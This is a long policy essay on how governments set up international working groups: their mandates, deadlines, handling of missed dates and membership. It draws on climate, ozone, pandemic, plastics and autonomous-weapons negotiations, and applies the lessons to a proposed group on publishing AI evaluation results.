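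Nobody was sure what that phrase meant. It does not appear in the 1992 treaty, and WRI's *Q & A* (2011) describes it as the least clear of the three options. Earth Negotiations Bulletin warned that countries might use it as an "escape hatch" to avoid a new protocol.

Other parts of the decision, which Schueneman's *Understanding COP17's "Durban Platform"* reproduces in full, are much clearer. The parties set up one new group, whose product would be "applicable to all Parties", and told it to finish "no later than 2015" so that the COP could adopt the product at its 21st session. They also ordered the Bali group to close within a year. They did not mention Annex I or the principle that rich and poor countries have different responsibilities, although developing countries had insisted on that principle for two decades.

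The group then reached the Paris Agreement in steps:

- **Doha, December 2012.** The group planned to consider the elements of a draft by the end of 2014 and to have a negotiating text before May 2015 (UNFCCC's *Draft conclusions proposed by the Co-Chairs* (2012)).
- **Warsaw, November 2013.** Rich and poor countries fought over whether to keep the old division between them. The meeting ran almost two days late and ended in another huddle, according to the magazine Third World Resurgence. Governments agreed to prepare national "contributions" to the 2015 agreement, a word that China and India preferred to "commitments".
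- **Lima, December 2014.** The parties agreed on elements for a draft.
- **Geneva, February 2015.** Delegates completed a negotiating text, three months ahead of the date they had set at Doha.
- **Paris, December 2015.** The group handed its draft to the COP on 5 December, and governments adopted the agreement on 12 December.

In July 2015, five months before the negotiations on the Paris treaty ended, lawyers were still setting out the options for its legal form in papers such as IIED's *Options for the Legal Form of the Paris Outcome* (2015). Negotiators eventually wrote a treaty that legally requires every country to submit its own target but not to meet it. This was close to what WRI had feared in 2011, when it saw "little point in launching yet another ad hoc working group" that would produce only unilateral pledges. But the treaty also requires countries to submit new targets every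 five years and to report on their progress.

The preamble to UNFCCC's *Draft Agreement* (2015), dated 9 December, also includes the principle missing from the Durban text, "common but differentiated responsibilities", now with the qualification "in the light of different national circumstances". Leaving the principle out of the mandate had got the talks started, but developing countries had not given it up.

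At Durban, the parties gave the group a second task, to "identify and to explore options" for larger emission cuts before 2020, but didn't require it to produce anything. The group could complete this task by holding workshops, and the emissions gap that had worried the parties in 2011 remained when they met in Paris.

### Dubai, 2015: the disputed issues first

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are gases that replaced ozone-damaging chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners. They don't damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so some governments wanted to add them to the Montreal Protocol. Others replied that greenhouse gases belonged under the climate treaty. The Indian magazine Down To Earth reported that parties meeting in Bangkok in October 2013 could not even agree to form a contact group, a temporary group for discussing a text.

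During 2015, the parties to the Montreal Protocol moved from informal talks in Bangkok and Vienna to a contact group, whose mandate they agreed at the end of October. A week later, in Dubai, they adopted a plan for the following year. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVII/1* commits them to work "to an HFC amendment in 2016 by first resolving challenges". The contact group would turn to the amendment proposals only after resolving those challenges.

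The challenges were mostly about money, time and hot weather. Some factories in developing countries had already converted once or twice, from one banned gas to another and then to HFCs. Their governments would be foolish to accept an end date for HFCs before knowing whether the Protocol's fund would pay for another conversion. If the fund would pay, they could start discussing dates.

In Dubai, the parties therefore endorsed several answers before negotiating the cuts. Rich countries would provide extra money "if obligations are agreed to". Factories that had converted before would be eligible for this money, and developing countries could choose which gases and industries to tackle first. The parties also recognised the need for an exemption for very hot countries. These answers were conditional, since "nothing should be considered agreed until everything is agreed", so no country weakened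 its bargaining position by accepting one early.

Even this wording was hard to agree on. Down To Earth's *MOP concludes with a hope to bring an amendment* quotes an observer who blamed a delay of at least a few hours on the word "adopted". The sentence on the 2016 amendment omits that word, and the parties promised only to work towards an amendment.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol still adopted the amendment in Kigali in October 2016. The Kigali Amendment requires countries to reduce HFCs by more than 80% over about three decades, with later starting dates for developing countries. By mid-2025, 163 parties had ratified it, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

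| | Berlin Mandate (1995) | Bali Action Plan (2007) | Durban Platform (2011) | Dubai Pathway (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emissions of industrialised countries | Five broad themes for all countries, with Kyoto targets in a parallel group | Climate action by all countries after 2020, with the content mostly open | One family of gases |
| Product | Text with numerical targets | "An agreed outcome" | One agreement "applicable to all Parties" | Treaty amendment |
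| Legal form | "A protocol or another legal instrument" | Not stated | Three options, one of them unclear | Amendment to the Montreal Protocol |
| Date | 1997 | 2009 | 2015 | 2016 |
| Receiving body | Third COP | 15th COP | 21st COP | Meetings of the parties to the Montreal Protocol |
| Result | Kyoto Protocol, on time, without duties to cut emissions for developing countries and without US ratification | No agreement at Copenhagen; closed in 2012 after three extensions | Paris Agreement, on time, with targets that countries set for themselves | Kigali Amendment, on time |

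### Was it the wording?

Three of these four groups finished on time with a treaty or an amendment. The fourth, whose mandate defined its product most loosely, did not. Four cases are too few to prove that precise mandates succeed, and one of the three successes fits that pattern poorly.

The Durban text is imprecise. Brookings' *The Durban Platform* called its central phrase "exceedingly vague", and Bodansky described the whole decision as "an empty vessel", with a good deal about timing and almost nothing about substance. The Bali text contains far more detail about climate policy, yet the Copenhagen talks that followed it went worse than the Paris talks that followed Durban, so detail does not explain the difference.

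A mandate seems to help when it settles an argument that would otherwise use up the group's time. The parties at Durban were clear about who would be covered, how many groups there would be and when the work would end. The first two questions had caused a lot of the trouble after Bali. The Dubai text contains no figures for cutting HFCs, but it deals with who pays, a question that had stopped many governments from discussing figures.

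However, governments can write a clear mandate only where they already agree. As with deadlines, the groups with clear mandates may have had easier problems. Bodansky thinks that what states wanted mattered more than the forum or procedure. In the 1990s, industrialised countries wanted an agreement, so they negotiated seriously. By 2012, the European Union was the only major economy clearly willing to exchange binding commitments with others. Bodansky expected the Durban group to remain stuck in "a meta-negotiation about what to negotiate" until states agreed on a general approach. At Warsaw they moved towards one based on national contributions, although the wording of the mandate had not changed.

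The announcement by the United States and China in November 2014 may have mattered even more. After months of private talks, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly presented climate targets in Beijing for the world's two largest emitters, each of which had long cited the other as a reason for caution. It is difficult to imagine the Paris Agreement without the announcement, whatever the parties had written at Durban.

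Still, the two presidents built on the mandate. In their joint announcement they promised to work for "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force", the exact wording from the 3 a.m. huddle. They also added the qualification about "different national circumstances" that appears in the Paris text. The mandate gave the two governments a date, a goal and some acceptable wording, but the political will had to come from them.

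The main rival explanation for Kigali, that substitutes for HFCs had become available and cheaper, has some support. PHCPPros' trade-press article *World could agree to HFC phase-down in 2016* quotes the head of the American air-conditioning manufacturers' association, who welcomed the Dubai result and said its members were already researching alternatives. Companies that owned patents on the new gases also stood to gain from a treaty that phased down the old ones.

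But cost was still in dispute at Dubai, where the parties listed conversion costs, technology transfer and intellectual property among the matters that needed more progress. If substitutes had been cheap everywhere, developing countries would have had much less reason to bargain over who would pay for them. The price of substitutes probably explains American industry's support better than it explains India's.

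Politics had also shifted before anyone wrote the Dubai text. Island states, India, the EU and North America had each proposed an amendment, and the last countries opposed to a contact group had dropped their objections. The American and Chinese presidents had agreed to cooperate on HFCs in June 2013, but the meeting in Bangkok still failed four months later, so their agreement was not enough by itself. The Montreal Protocol also had a fund that had been paying for factory conversions since the early 1990s, an advantage that no drafter could copy into a mandate.

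Bali and Durban make the most useful comparison because the forum, the consensus rule and most of the issues were the same. But the Durban group had four years instead of two, and it could learn from Copenhagen. The wording of the mandate probably helped at Durban and Dubai, but it is impossible to say how much. A drafter can at least avoid the Bali mistake of leaving a group to work out what it is supposed to produce.

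### When to create no group

A new working group takes up the time of officials and experts, who are often the same people that existing groups depend on. In three situations, a summit should not create one.

A new group's task may already belong to an existing body. Two international bodies already assess scientific evidence on AI: the group behind the International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel. A summit could put its question to one of them. Governments should also close old groups before they open new ones, or at least set a closing date for the old ones, as the parties did at Durban.

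The test should be whether an existing body has the same product to deliver, a deadline for it and the power to do the work. Otherwise, "already assigned" can be an excuse. Opponents of an HFC amendment could truthfully say that the climate treaty covered these gases, but nobody under that treaty was preparing to phase out their production.

One risk is that no government will act on the group's result. A government that intends to use the result can usually name the law, budget or regulator it would affect. Before a summit creates a group, the host could ask each supporter to do this in one sentence. If the supporters all answer that the result would "inform discussions", the host could have a university write the report for less money.

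This test would rule out a few worthwhile groups. A technical study may go unused for years and then become important after an accident or an election. But such a study doesn't need diplomats to negotiate it, and a research grant may suit it better than a mandate.

The group is a way to postpone a decision. When the parties in Bangkok could not agree to discuss an HFC amendment, they asked experts for another report on alternatives. Governments that opposed the amendment could accept more study without conceding anything.

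It can be hard to tell from outside whether governments are preparing or delaying. Some of the wait before the Dubai mandate turned out to be useful, because the mandate refers back to criteria for judging alternatives that parties had set for a study in 2014. One way to tell the difference is to ask governments before a study begins which finding would change their position. Engineers can find out whether substitutes work at 45 degrees, if that is what governments want to know, but governments that no finding would satisfy will respond to the study by requesting another.

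### From a summit sentence to a mandate

The Paris Call's promise to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format still has no owner and no date, which makes it a good candidate for a working group. The network of AI safety institutes could supply the experts. The nine governments that signed will need the format to keep their promise, and designing it doesn't require them to postpone anything. A mandate might read:

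> The governments that signed the Paris Call establish a working group on the publication of AI test results. Each government may appoint one member from its AI safety institute or a similar public body. By 1 March 2027, the group will agree on which kinds of results are too sensitive to publish. It will then write a format of at most ten pages for describing the model, the test, the conditions and the result. The format will be a voluntary standard, and the group will not set risk thresholds or judge individual models. The group will send the format to the signatory governments by 14 May 2027. At the Geneva summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, each government will announce whether it will publish its own results in this format, and from what date. The group will then dissolve.

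The first task follows the Dubai order. Companies worry that published results will reveal trade secrets or show criminals what a model can do, and officials worry about national security. If the group left that argument until May, it could design a good table and then find that nobody was willing to fill it in. The mandate also states the legal form at the start so that members, unlike the delegates after Bali, know whether they are drafting a report or a rule.

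Excluding thresholds makes the format easier to agree on but, like the exclusion in Berlin, has a drawback. Readers would see a model's test result without any shared view of whether it was alarming. Without the United States, China, Google and Meta, the format could also miss many of the most capable models, even if it became standard among nine countries. Other governments and companies could adopt it later, and a short technical document is easier to adopt than a declaration.

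Switzerland is not a signatory either, so someone would have to ask the Swiss hosts for a slot on the programme. Diplomats would probably argue longest over the sentence about Geneva, because it requires each government to answer in public. If they insisted on removing that sentence, the group would fail the second test, and the governments would do better not to create the group.

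## Setting the deadline and handling a missed one

Governments usually make the next big meeting a group's deadline, because somebody will be there to receive its work. If the group hasn't finished by then, they nearly always give it more time. In December 2026, UN members were still negotiating on plastic pollution, autonomous weapons and how to share dangerous pathogens, and all three sets of talks had missed an earlier deadline.

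### Why agreements come late

In 1988, Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker published bargaining experiments in which pairs of strangers, communicating by computer, had a fixed number of minutes to divide lottery tickets. Each ticket improved a player's chance of winning a cash prize. If the two had not agreed when time ran out, neither could win anything. Many pairs agreed only in the last seconds. Varying the conditions of the game changed the terms of the deals much more than it changed this last-second rush.

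Something similar happens with lawsuits. Williams found in 1983 that 70% of the lawsuits in one sample settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13% settled on the day of the trial.

People wait because an early concession is hard to take back, and the other side might have conceded first. Suppose a deal is worth 10 points to a government, which could have it today by giving up something worth 4, for a net gain of 6. If the other side gives in first, the government keeps all 10. Early in the talks, there might be a 1% chance each day that the other side gives in and a 0.1% chance that the talks collapse. Waiting one more day then brings an expected gain of 0.04 points (1% of 4) and an expected loss of 0.006 (0.1% of 6), so the government waits.

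On the last day, conceding earns the government 6 points for certain. Refusing earns it 10 if the other side gives in and nothing otherwise, so it should refuse only if it thinks the other side is more than 60% likely to give in.

If everyone expects an extension, though, refusing on the last day causes only some delay. The government can keep waiting as it did at the start, and the deadline puts little pressure on it to agree. In economists' models, bargainers reach more deals when the consequences of missing the deadline are worse.

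*The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998) pools earlier research. High time pressure made negotiators concede and cooperate more, and made agreement more likely. But the effect on their strategy was weaker in complex negotiations than in simple ones, and time pressure had less effect against a tough, inflexible opponent. UN talks are complex and usually include at least one such opponent.

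### Changing course halfway

A deadline can also affect a group long before the last day. In *Time and Transition in Work Teams*, Gersick (1988) followed eight teams from their first meeting to their last. According to Psych Safety's summary of the same name, they included graduate students, a fundraising committee, a bank task force and a group of hospital administrators.

Each team settled on an approach as soon as it started and kept to it until about halfway between its first meeting and its deadline. Then, in a short burst, nearly all the teams dropped old habits, went back to their supervisors and tried new ideas. Theories of the time had predicted that a team would pass gradually through a series of stages. The midpoint change happened whether a project lasted days or months, which suggests that the teams were reacting to the calendar more than to the amount of work they had done.

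Eight teams is a small sample, but later work supports the main finding. Waller, Zellmer-Bruhn and Giambatista (2002), in *Watching the clock*, studied 38 groups and changed the deadline for some of them partway through. Members paid steadily more attention to time as the deadline approached, with no jump in the middle, yet the groups still moved on to new tasks at or near the midpoint. Psych Safety also cites a 1997 criticism that the pattern shows how people pace a task to a deadline, not how groups naturally develop. Pacing is still the more relevant of the two for anyone setting a deadline.

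Two of the climate groups fit the pattern. Halfway to their deadlines, the Bali group announced a shift to full negotiations and the Durban group turned to national contributions. But the climate conference meets every year, so both midpoints coincided with a conference where delegates were likely to decide something anyway. Picking up the pace halfway also doesn't guarantee that a group will finish on time, since the Bali group still missed its deadline at Copenhagen.

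A review at the midpoint still makes sense, because members may be more willing than usual to drop an approach that isn't working. They probably won't listen in the first quarter of the schedule, and by the last quarter it is too late to change the approach.

### Where governments differ from players in a laboratory

*Time to Agree*, a 2011 article by the political scientist Marco Pinfari, compares 68 episodes of negotiation over territorial conflicts since the end of the Cold War. Time pressure was sometimes associated with broad agreements, but durable settlements came only when the pressure was low or absent. Pressure did the most harm when decisions were complex and the parties had many issues to settle at once.

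The selection problem arises here too, because mediators may impose the tightest deadlines in the most violent conflicts, where any settlement would be fragile. Still, the finding about complexity matches the 1998 review. A short deadline probably works better for a narrow product, such as a format for reporting test results, than for a treaty with twenty linked articles.

Negotiations between states differ from Roth's game in several ways. Both players in the game gained from any deal, whereas a government may prefer no agreement. A player could decide alone in the last five seconds, but a diplomat needs instructions from a capital, where it may be the middle of the night. With more than 100 governments in the room, the last concession has to satisfy everyone, not just one partner.

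A deadline puts the most pressure on governments that would lose something by missing it. If only the governments that want a strong agreement would lose something, they will make the concessions. A host choosing a date should therefore ask what the reluctant governments would lose if they missed it. An expiring treaty or budget may give them a reason to compromise, but an awkward press conference probably won't.

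The host should also leave time for governments to approve the result. The mandate sketched above for the Paris Call gives ministries five weeks before the Geneva summit to read the format and decide whether to use it.

### Pandemics: an agreement without its annex

In December 2021, the members of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, set up a group to write an international agreement on pandemics. The group was due to report to the World Health Assembly, the members' yearly meeting, in May 2024. It missed that date, and the Assembly extended the deadline by up to a year. According to WHO, the Assembly adopted the legally binding agreement on 20 May 2025.

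The negotiators met their second deadline by leaving out the hardest part, a system for sharing pathogens and the benefits from them. A country that detected a dangerous new virus would quickly share samples and genetic data. In return, countries would get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines. Poorer countries fear that they will share a virus and then be among the last to get the vaccine, as many were during COVID-19. Countries with large drug companies are wary of what those companies would have to give away. The Assembly left this dispute to a new working group, which was to write an annex by May 2026.

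The annex was still not ready in May 2026. In June, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) appealed to heads of government to help the world "finish what it started". In July, WHO (2026) reported that members had made progress but needed more talks. In September, WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026) reported further progress.

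The September meeting looks slower in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network. Delegates discussed which laboratories and databases would take part, what countries must do after detecting a pathogen, and whom an advisory group would report to. They were also still discussing the term "pathogen with pandemic potential", and the draft included a note about whether to exclude influenza viruses. They reached no consensus, although delegations told Third World Network that positions were converging. A few delegations said there was no reason to rush, given the stakes.

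Others disagreed. That same month, in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), one of the agreement's architects spoke about the risks of delay. In early November, Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026) reported that Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, was joining the group's leadership. She had co-chaired the final year of talks on the main agreement. The group's ninth meeting ended on 13 November, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new date.

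Splitting off the annex let the Assembly adopt the rest of the text, but countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly has adopted the annex too. Governments that want the main agreement therefore have to keep working on the part they find painful, which is an advantage, but the link also delays the parts everyone accepted in 2025. If the group meets its new date, countries will be able to sign three years after the original deadline.

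### Plastics: a new chair and a new text

The plastics treaty talks began in 2022 with a two-year timeline (CNA, *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March*, 2026). The session meant to be the last, in Busan, South Korea, ended without a treaty at the end of 2024, and negotiators planned to continue in 2025 (PINA, *Plastic pollution treaty negotiations adjourn in Busan, to resume next year*, 2024). They met in Geneva in August 2025 and again failed to reach a deal. A dispute over a cap on production has kept the talks stuck (Jendrischik, *Plastikabkommen*, 2026).

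As at Bali, the group negotiating the plastics treaty has spent years arguing about what it is supposed to produce. About 100 countries want the treaty to address growing plastic production, and the European Union has said it can't accept one that covers only waste. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit on production, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* (5 December 2026). The UN resolution that started the talks refers to the full life cycle of plastics. Senegal's delegate considers this perfectly clear, but the governments that oppose production limits evidently read it differently.

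Deferring a hard issue to an annex works only if both sides still need something from it. The pandemic negotiators did this with pathogen sharing, and drug-producing countries have a reason to come back and finish the annex because they need other countries to share viruses. The same approach would not work for the production cap, because oil producers would get all they want from a treaty on waste and would have no reason to return to negotiate production.

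The negotiators instead elected a new chair, Julio Cordano of Chile, in February 2026. *Traité plastique* (Jennifer D., 2026) describes the informal meeting planned for Nairobi from 30 June to 3 July to revive the talks. Much of this work has been private, and Eco-Business' *As plastic talks move behind closed doors, observers worry* reports complaints from people who want a strong agreement and say the organisers are excluding them.

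In August, a year after the failure in Geneva, a new "aid to negotiations" appeared with options for each article. Campaigners quoted in SEJ's *One Year On And The Global Plastics Treaty 'Is Going Backwards'* (2026) warned that it diluted key measures. By December, the document had an optional exception for national security and an article on the treaty's scope, with wording that delegates could use to rule out limits on production. A lawyer at the Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, told KSL that the document "reads like the U.S. and Saudi wish list". The head of an American plastics industry group called it a positive procedural step.

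Cordano replied that the text had to be acceptable to everybody in the end. The oil producers can do without a treaty, so a chair who needs their consent will tend to move the text towards them. The 100 countries on the other side then have to decide how much of their aim to give up to get something signed.

Delegates planned to discuss the document in the second week of December, and formal talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027. According to CNA, the chair, Cordano, thinks a deal is possible then. Chairs generally have to sound hopeful, and in December Cordano himself described "legitimate divergences" that remain solvable.

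### Autonomous weapons: two more years

Autonomous weapons can pick out and attack targets with little or no human control. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members and separate protocols on particular weapons. In 2017 a formal group of government experts took over the work, and members renewed its mandate repeatedly. When they last did so, in 2023, they asked the group to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, without deciding what kind, and to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

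The experts agreed on a non-binding text in early September 2026. *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (The News International, 2026) called it a breakthrough, while *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) called it "heavily watered-down". Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but also followed the November conference closely and gives the most detailed account of how its text changed.

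Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed that it should launch negotiations. Most members supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen wanted to finish within a year. On the Monday, Russia blocked the agenda. The rest of the week went like this, according to Løvold:

- **Thursday evening.** The draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
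- **Friday afternoon.** A new version proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed to understand.
- **Friday night.** The supporters of a treaty gave way in steps, from a protocol to an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
- **About 2 a.m. on Saturday.** The text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the verb and to the prohibitions and restrictions.
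- **By 3:30 a.m.** "Elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The talks ended after 4 a.m. with an agreement to work out by 2028 an instrument that may or may not be legally binding. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from Russia in particular. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States.

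The concessions came in a rush at the end, as in Roth's experiments, but nearly all of them came from one side. Without a decision, the supporters of a treaty would have gained nothing, while Russia would have kept the freedom it already had. Moscow had reportedly given its head of delegation no authority to accept negotiations of any kind, in which case pressure at the conference could not have changed Russia's position.

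The supporters did gain something. The experts previously had to formulate elements of an instrument, and now they have a deadline to write the instrument itself. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, agreed, but told reporters that the glass could also look half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026.

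Activists say drones able to choose and strike targets by themselves are already in use in a few conflicts, though not yet widely. If the trend continues, governments negotiating in 2028 will probably find these weapons harder to give up, because their armies will own and depend on them.

### Choices after a missed date

A one-year extension allowed the pandemic negotiators to reach an agreement. Governments moved the deadline to the next Assembly and kept the same group, which already had a long draft to work from. In the weapons talks, each renewal added little time, but the members have now spent more than a decade on the subject without having to decide at any renewal whether that total was reasonable.

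**A partial agreement** lets governments keep what they have settled, but negotiators can no longer trade concessions on the easier parts for progress on the hard part. For instance, a poor country might accept stricter disease surveillance in exchange for guaranteed vaccines. Once the surveillance rules are final, it has less to offer. The pandemic negotiators limited this problem by making signature depend on the annex, but this delayed the rest of the agreement.

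**A new chair or text** is useful if delegates have lost trust in the old one or can't follow a draft full of alternatives. The plastics talks have taken more than a year and a half since the failed Geneva session to return to formal negotiations on the substance. The countries that want production limits also have a less favourable document than they hoped for. A chair can clarify positions and suggest a trade, but Cordano, who chairs the plastics talks, can't make Saudi Arabia want production limits.

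**A smaller coalition** could quickly give supporters a strong text. Farge reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process on weapons outside the convention, whose consensus rule gives each member a veto. After the convention's members agreed in 1996 only to restrict landmines, a group led by Canada wrote a full ban outside the convention, which opened for signature in December 1997. Russia, the United States and China have not joined it. A weapons treaty made this way would probably lack the same three countries, which are among those most able to build the weapons. It might still make the weapons less respectable, and supporters would no longer have to weaken each draft for governments that may never join.

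**Ending the group** is an option no one has chosen in these three cases. Supporters would have to admit failure in public, while opponents lose little by continuing to attend. But a stalled group can hold up a better alternative. Anyone who now proposes a separate weapons treaty has to explain to cautious governments why they shouldn't wait for the result in 2028.

### Telling a useful extension from drift

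The most useful sign of progress is a shrinking list of disputed points. Drafters usually put disputed words in square brackets, so an outsider can compare the brackets in two versions of a text. The count can be misleading, because a text with 200 brackets about wording may be closer to agreement than one with a single bracket around a production cap. The count can also fall because supporters have deleted whatever was controversial, as they did in Geneva in November, so it helps to check which words remain.

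A useful extension also includes specific tasks for specific people. The pandemic group did this fairly well in 2026. Its members adopted an autumn timetable, asked the secretariat for papers on laboratories and sequence databases by 25 September, and scheduled informal meetings from 5 to 9 October to prepare draft wording for November. But some of the questions on that timetable were very basic for a group that should have finished four months earlier, and the delegations that saw no reason to hurry were presumably not treating May 2027 as a firm limit.

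The plastics talks have a date for the next session and a document to discuss, but the main disagreement has not narrowed. It may have widened, since delegates now also have to settle the treaty's scope. In Nairobi, it would be a good sign if an oil-producing country named a measure on production that it could accept, even a weak one such as reporting how much plastic it makes, and a bad sign if countries again offered only general support for ending pollution.

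The weapons group has two years to deliver a specified product, which is better than its old mandate. But the governments that weakened the text have not indicated what they would accept in 2028 that they refused in 2026. If they still haven't after the first year, that would be a better time for supporters to start a separate treaty than after another night of negotiating away text.

Before agreeing to an extension, governments should ask the holdouts what they expect to be different by the new date. Good answers include a technical study that is still missing or a coming election. If nobody has an answer, the group will probably be no closer to agreement a year later. Delay also does more damage when the subject is AI, because the models can change a great deal between two summits.

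The consequences of missing a deadline are easier to settle before anyone has missed it. The Paris Call mandate could add a sentence such as "If the members cannot agree by 1 March on whether a kind of result is too sensitive to publish, the format will leave it out." Geneva would then receive a format even if the members still disagreed. This rule favours members who want to publish less, since they only have to keep disagreeing. The opposite rule, under which governments publish everything the members have not agreed to exclude, would put pressure on those members instead, but getting nine governments to sign it would be much harder.

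## Choosing members, chair, decision rule and staff

The mandate sketched for the Paris Call gives each of nine governments one seat but doesn't specify who would chair the group, how it would make decisions or who would write its drafts. If a summit leaves these matters open, the members have to settle them at their first meeting, when each already knows which answers would suit its government. Three older bodies settled them in quite different ways.

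| | Working Group on Internet Governance (2004–2005) | Transitional Committee on loss and damage (2023) | Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (since 1990) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Propose how to govern the internet | Design a climate fund | Report on substitutes for gases that the Montreal Protocol controls |
| Members | 40 people from governments, business and civil society | 24 government representatives | 18 to 22 experts, about half of them from developing countries |
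| Chair | A UN special adviser | Two co-chairs, from Finland and South Africa | Two or three co-chairs |
| Handling of disagreement | A list of options | Consensus on a text by the co-chairs | Consensus, with minority views in the report |
| Staff | A small temporary secretariat | The climate treaty's secretariat | Volunteer authors, with administrative help from the Ozone Secretariat |

### Speed against acceptance

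A small group can meet within days and go through a draft line by line, but governments outside the group may reject or ignore a text they had no part in writing.

Climate negotiators had this problem in November 2022, when they agreed at COP27 to create a fund for "loss and damage", the harm that climate change does to poorer countries through storms, floods and rising seas. They wanted a design within a year, and nearly 200 parties could not write one together, so they gave the job to a Transitional Committee of 24. According to UNFCCC's *Co-chairs’ Summary* (2023), developing countries had 14 seats and developed countries had ten. Of the 14, Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean had three each, small island states and the least developed countries had two each, and Armenia held one for countries in none of these categories.

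Members sat for groups of countries, so one person could speak for many governments. Bhutan's member made an offer on behalf of all the developing countries on the committee. After the key text had passed, Egypt's member said he would have to take it back to his constituency. A government without a seat usually had a member who would have to answer to it. The AI summit series has no such constituencies, so a small group of AI powers would represent only its own members.

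The Working Group on Internet Governance tried to win acceptance by having a varied membership. Governments could not agree at a UN summit in December 2003 on who should run the internet, so they asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a group that would report before a second summit, in Tunis in November 2005. Its members included the head of Tunisia's internet agency, a Cuban official for electronic commerce, campaigners, academics and company managers. They met four times in Geneva, for 15 days in all (Working Group on Internet Governance, 2005). At every meeting they held open consultations, where anyone with a stake could speak to them.

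The list of members contains no American official, although the main dispute was about the United States. The US Department of Commerce had to authorise changes to the root zone file, the master list that directs computers to the servers for endings such as ".org" or ".uk". The absence of an American official probably made it easier for the group to agree that "no single Government should have a pre-eminent role". At Tunis, governments took up the group's proposal for a discussion forum, now called the Internet Governance Forum, but the United States kept its oversight role until 2016.

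### Expertise against authority

Members of the internet group, including officials, took part in a personal capacity, so diplomats could explore ideas without committing their ministries, and the ministries could disown the result. Members of the Transitional Committee, by contrast, could commit their governments and spent much of their time protecting their governments' interests.

The Montreal Protocol separates technical advice from policy decisions. Governments put a technical question to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, its experts report what is possible and what it would cost, and governments then decide what to do. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, the panel "does not recommend policy" and does not judge national plans. Before the Kigali Amendment, for example, experts could establish which gases would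 cool a building in a very hot country, but governments had to negotiate whether such a country should get an exemption.

The panel can appoint a temporary task force for a question that needs special attention. A task force normally lasts no more than a year, and governments must confirm any that will last longer. The Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Replenishment Task Force (Decision XXXVII/6) Members* lists the members of a current one, which is estimating how much money the Protocol's fund will need. Governments can then use the same estimate as a starting point when they negotiate the sum.

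Governments keep some control over the panel by nominating its members and appointing them for up to four years at a time. Members may not be current government representatives, and they accept no instructions from governments. But a member must be nominated again to serve another term, so a government can quietly drop an expert whose findings it dislikes. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer*, members serve as unpaid volunteers alongside their other jobs. This favours people whose employers will give them the time.

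The International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel on AI do similar work. Before the UN panel existed, Carnegie Endowment (2024) recommended coordinating an independent expert report with a UN one. The UN could draw on the independent report's technical depth, and the independent report would gain political legitimacy. But tying the two too closely could slow or compromise the independent report.

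Governments ask the ozone panel specific questions because they will meet again within a year or so and have to decide something. AI governance lacks this half of the ozone arrangement. The experts on AI mostly write for readers who have asked no particular question and have no decision scheduled, and better experts would not help much with that.

### Where companies belong

Companies know things about their products that officials cannot easily find out, but they also gain or lose money from what officials decide. The ozone panel admits company experts as individuals and makes them declare their interests. Takeshi Eriguchi, who co-chairs its committee on medical and chemical uses, is a senior manager at AGC, a Japanese manufacturer of HFCs and related gases. The Ozone Secretariat publishes his declaration of this job on its *Medical and Chemical TOC Members* page.

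Members declare patents, shares, jobs and consultancies every year, and report any change within 30 days. A strong opinion does not count as a conflict of interest. If a member has a conflict, three quarters of the panel can exclude them from the part of the work it affects. Members may omit commercial secrets from their declarations, but must then stay out of every discussion and decision on related topics.

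This last rule would suit AI well. For example, if an AI company's safety manager refused to reveal that the company was about to sell a testing service, the manager could not help write an international standard for tests.

The chemical industry was an easier case, though. Several manufacturers competed to sell substitutes, so one company's expert could challenge another's claims, and some companies stood to gain from a strict rule. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and a limit on dangerous abilities would probably disadvantage all of them at least somewhat. Outsiders also need access to a model before they can check what its developer says about it. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised wanted independent evaluators beyond the government institutes, and more data on how models behave in everyday use, most of which companies hold.

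The internet group went further than the ozone panel by including as full members both the vice-chairman of ICANN's board and people who wanted to put ICANN under new control. ICANN is the American non-profit that manages internet names and addresses. This mix was tolerable because the group only offered options and could not decide ICANN's future.

Whether company engineers should be members depends on what the group is producing. They can be members of a group that works out how to test a model or describe a result, as long as they declare their interests and government testers can check their claims. If the group is deciding what companies may do, they should give evidence and answer questions but leave before the officials negotiate, because even a silent observer learns which government is wavering and can then lobby it.

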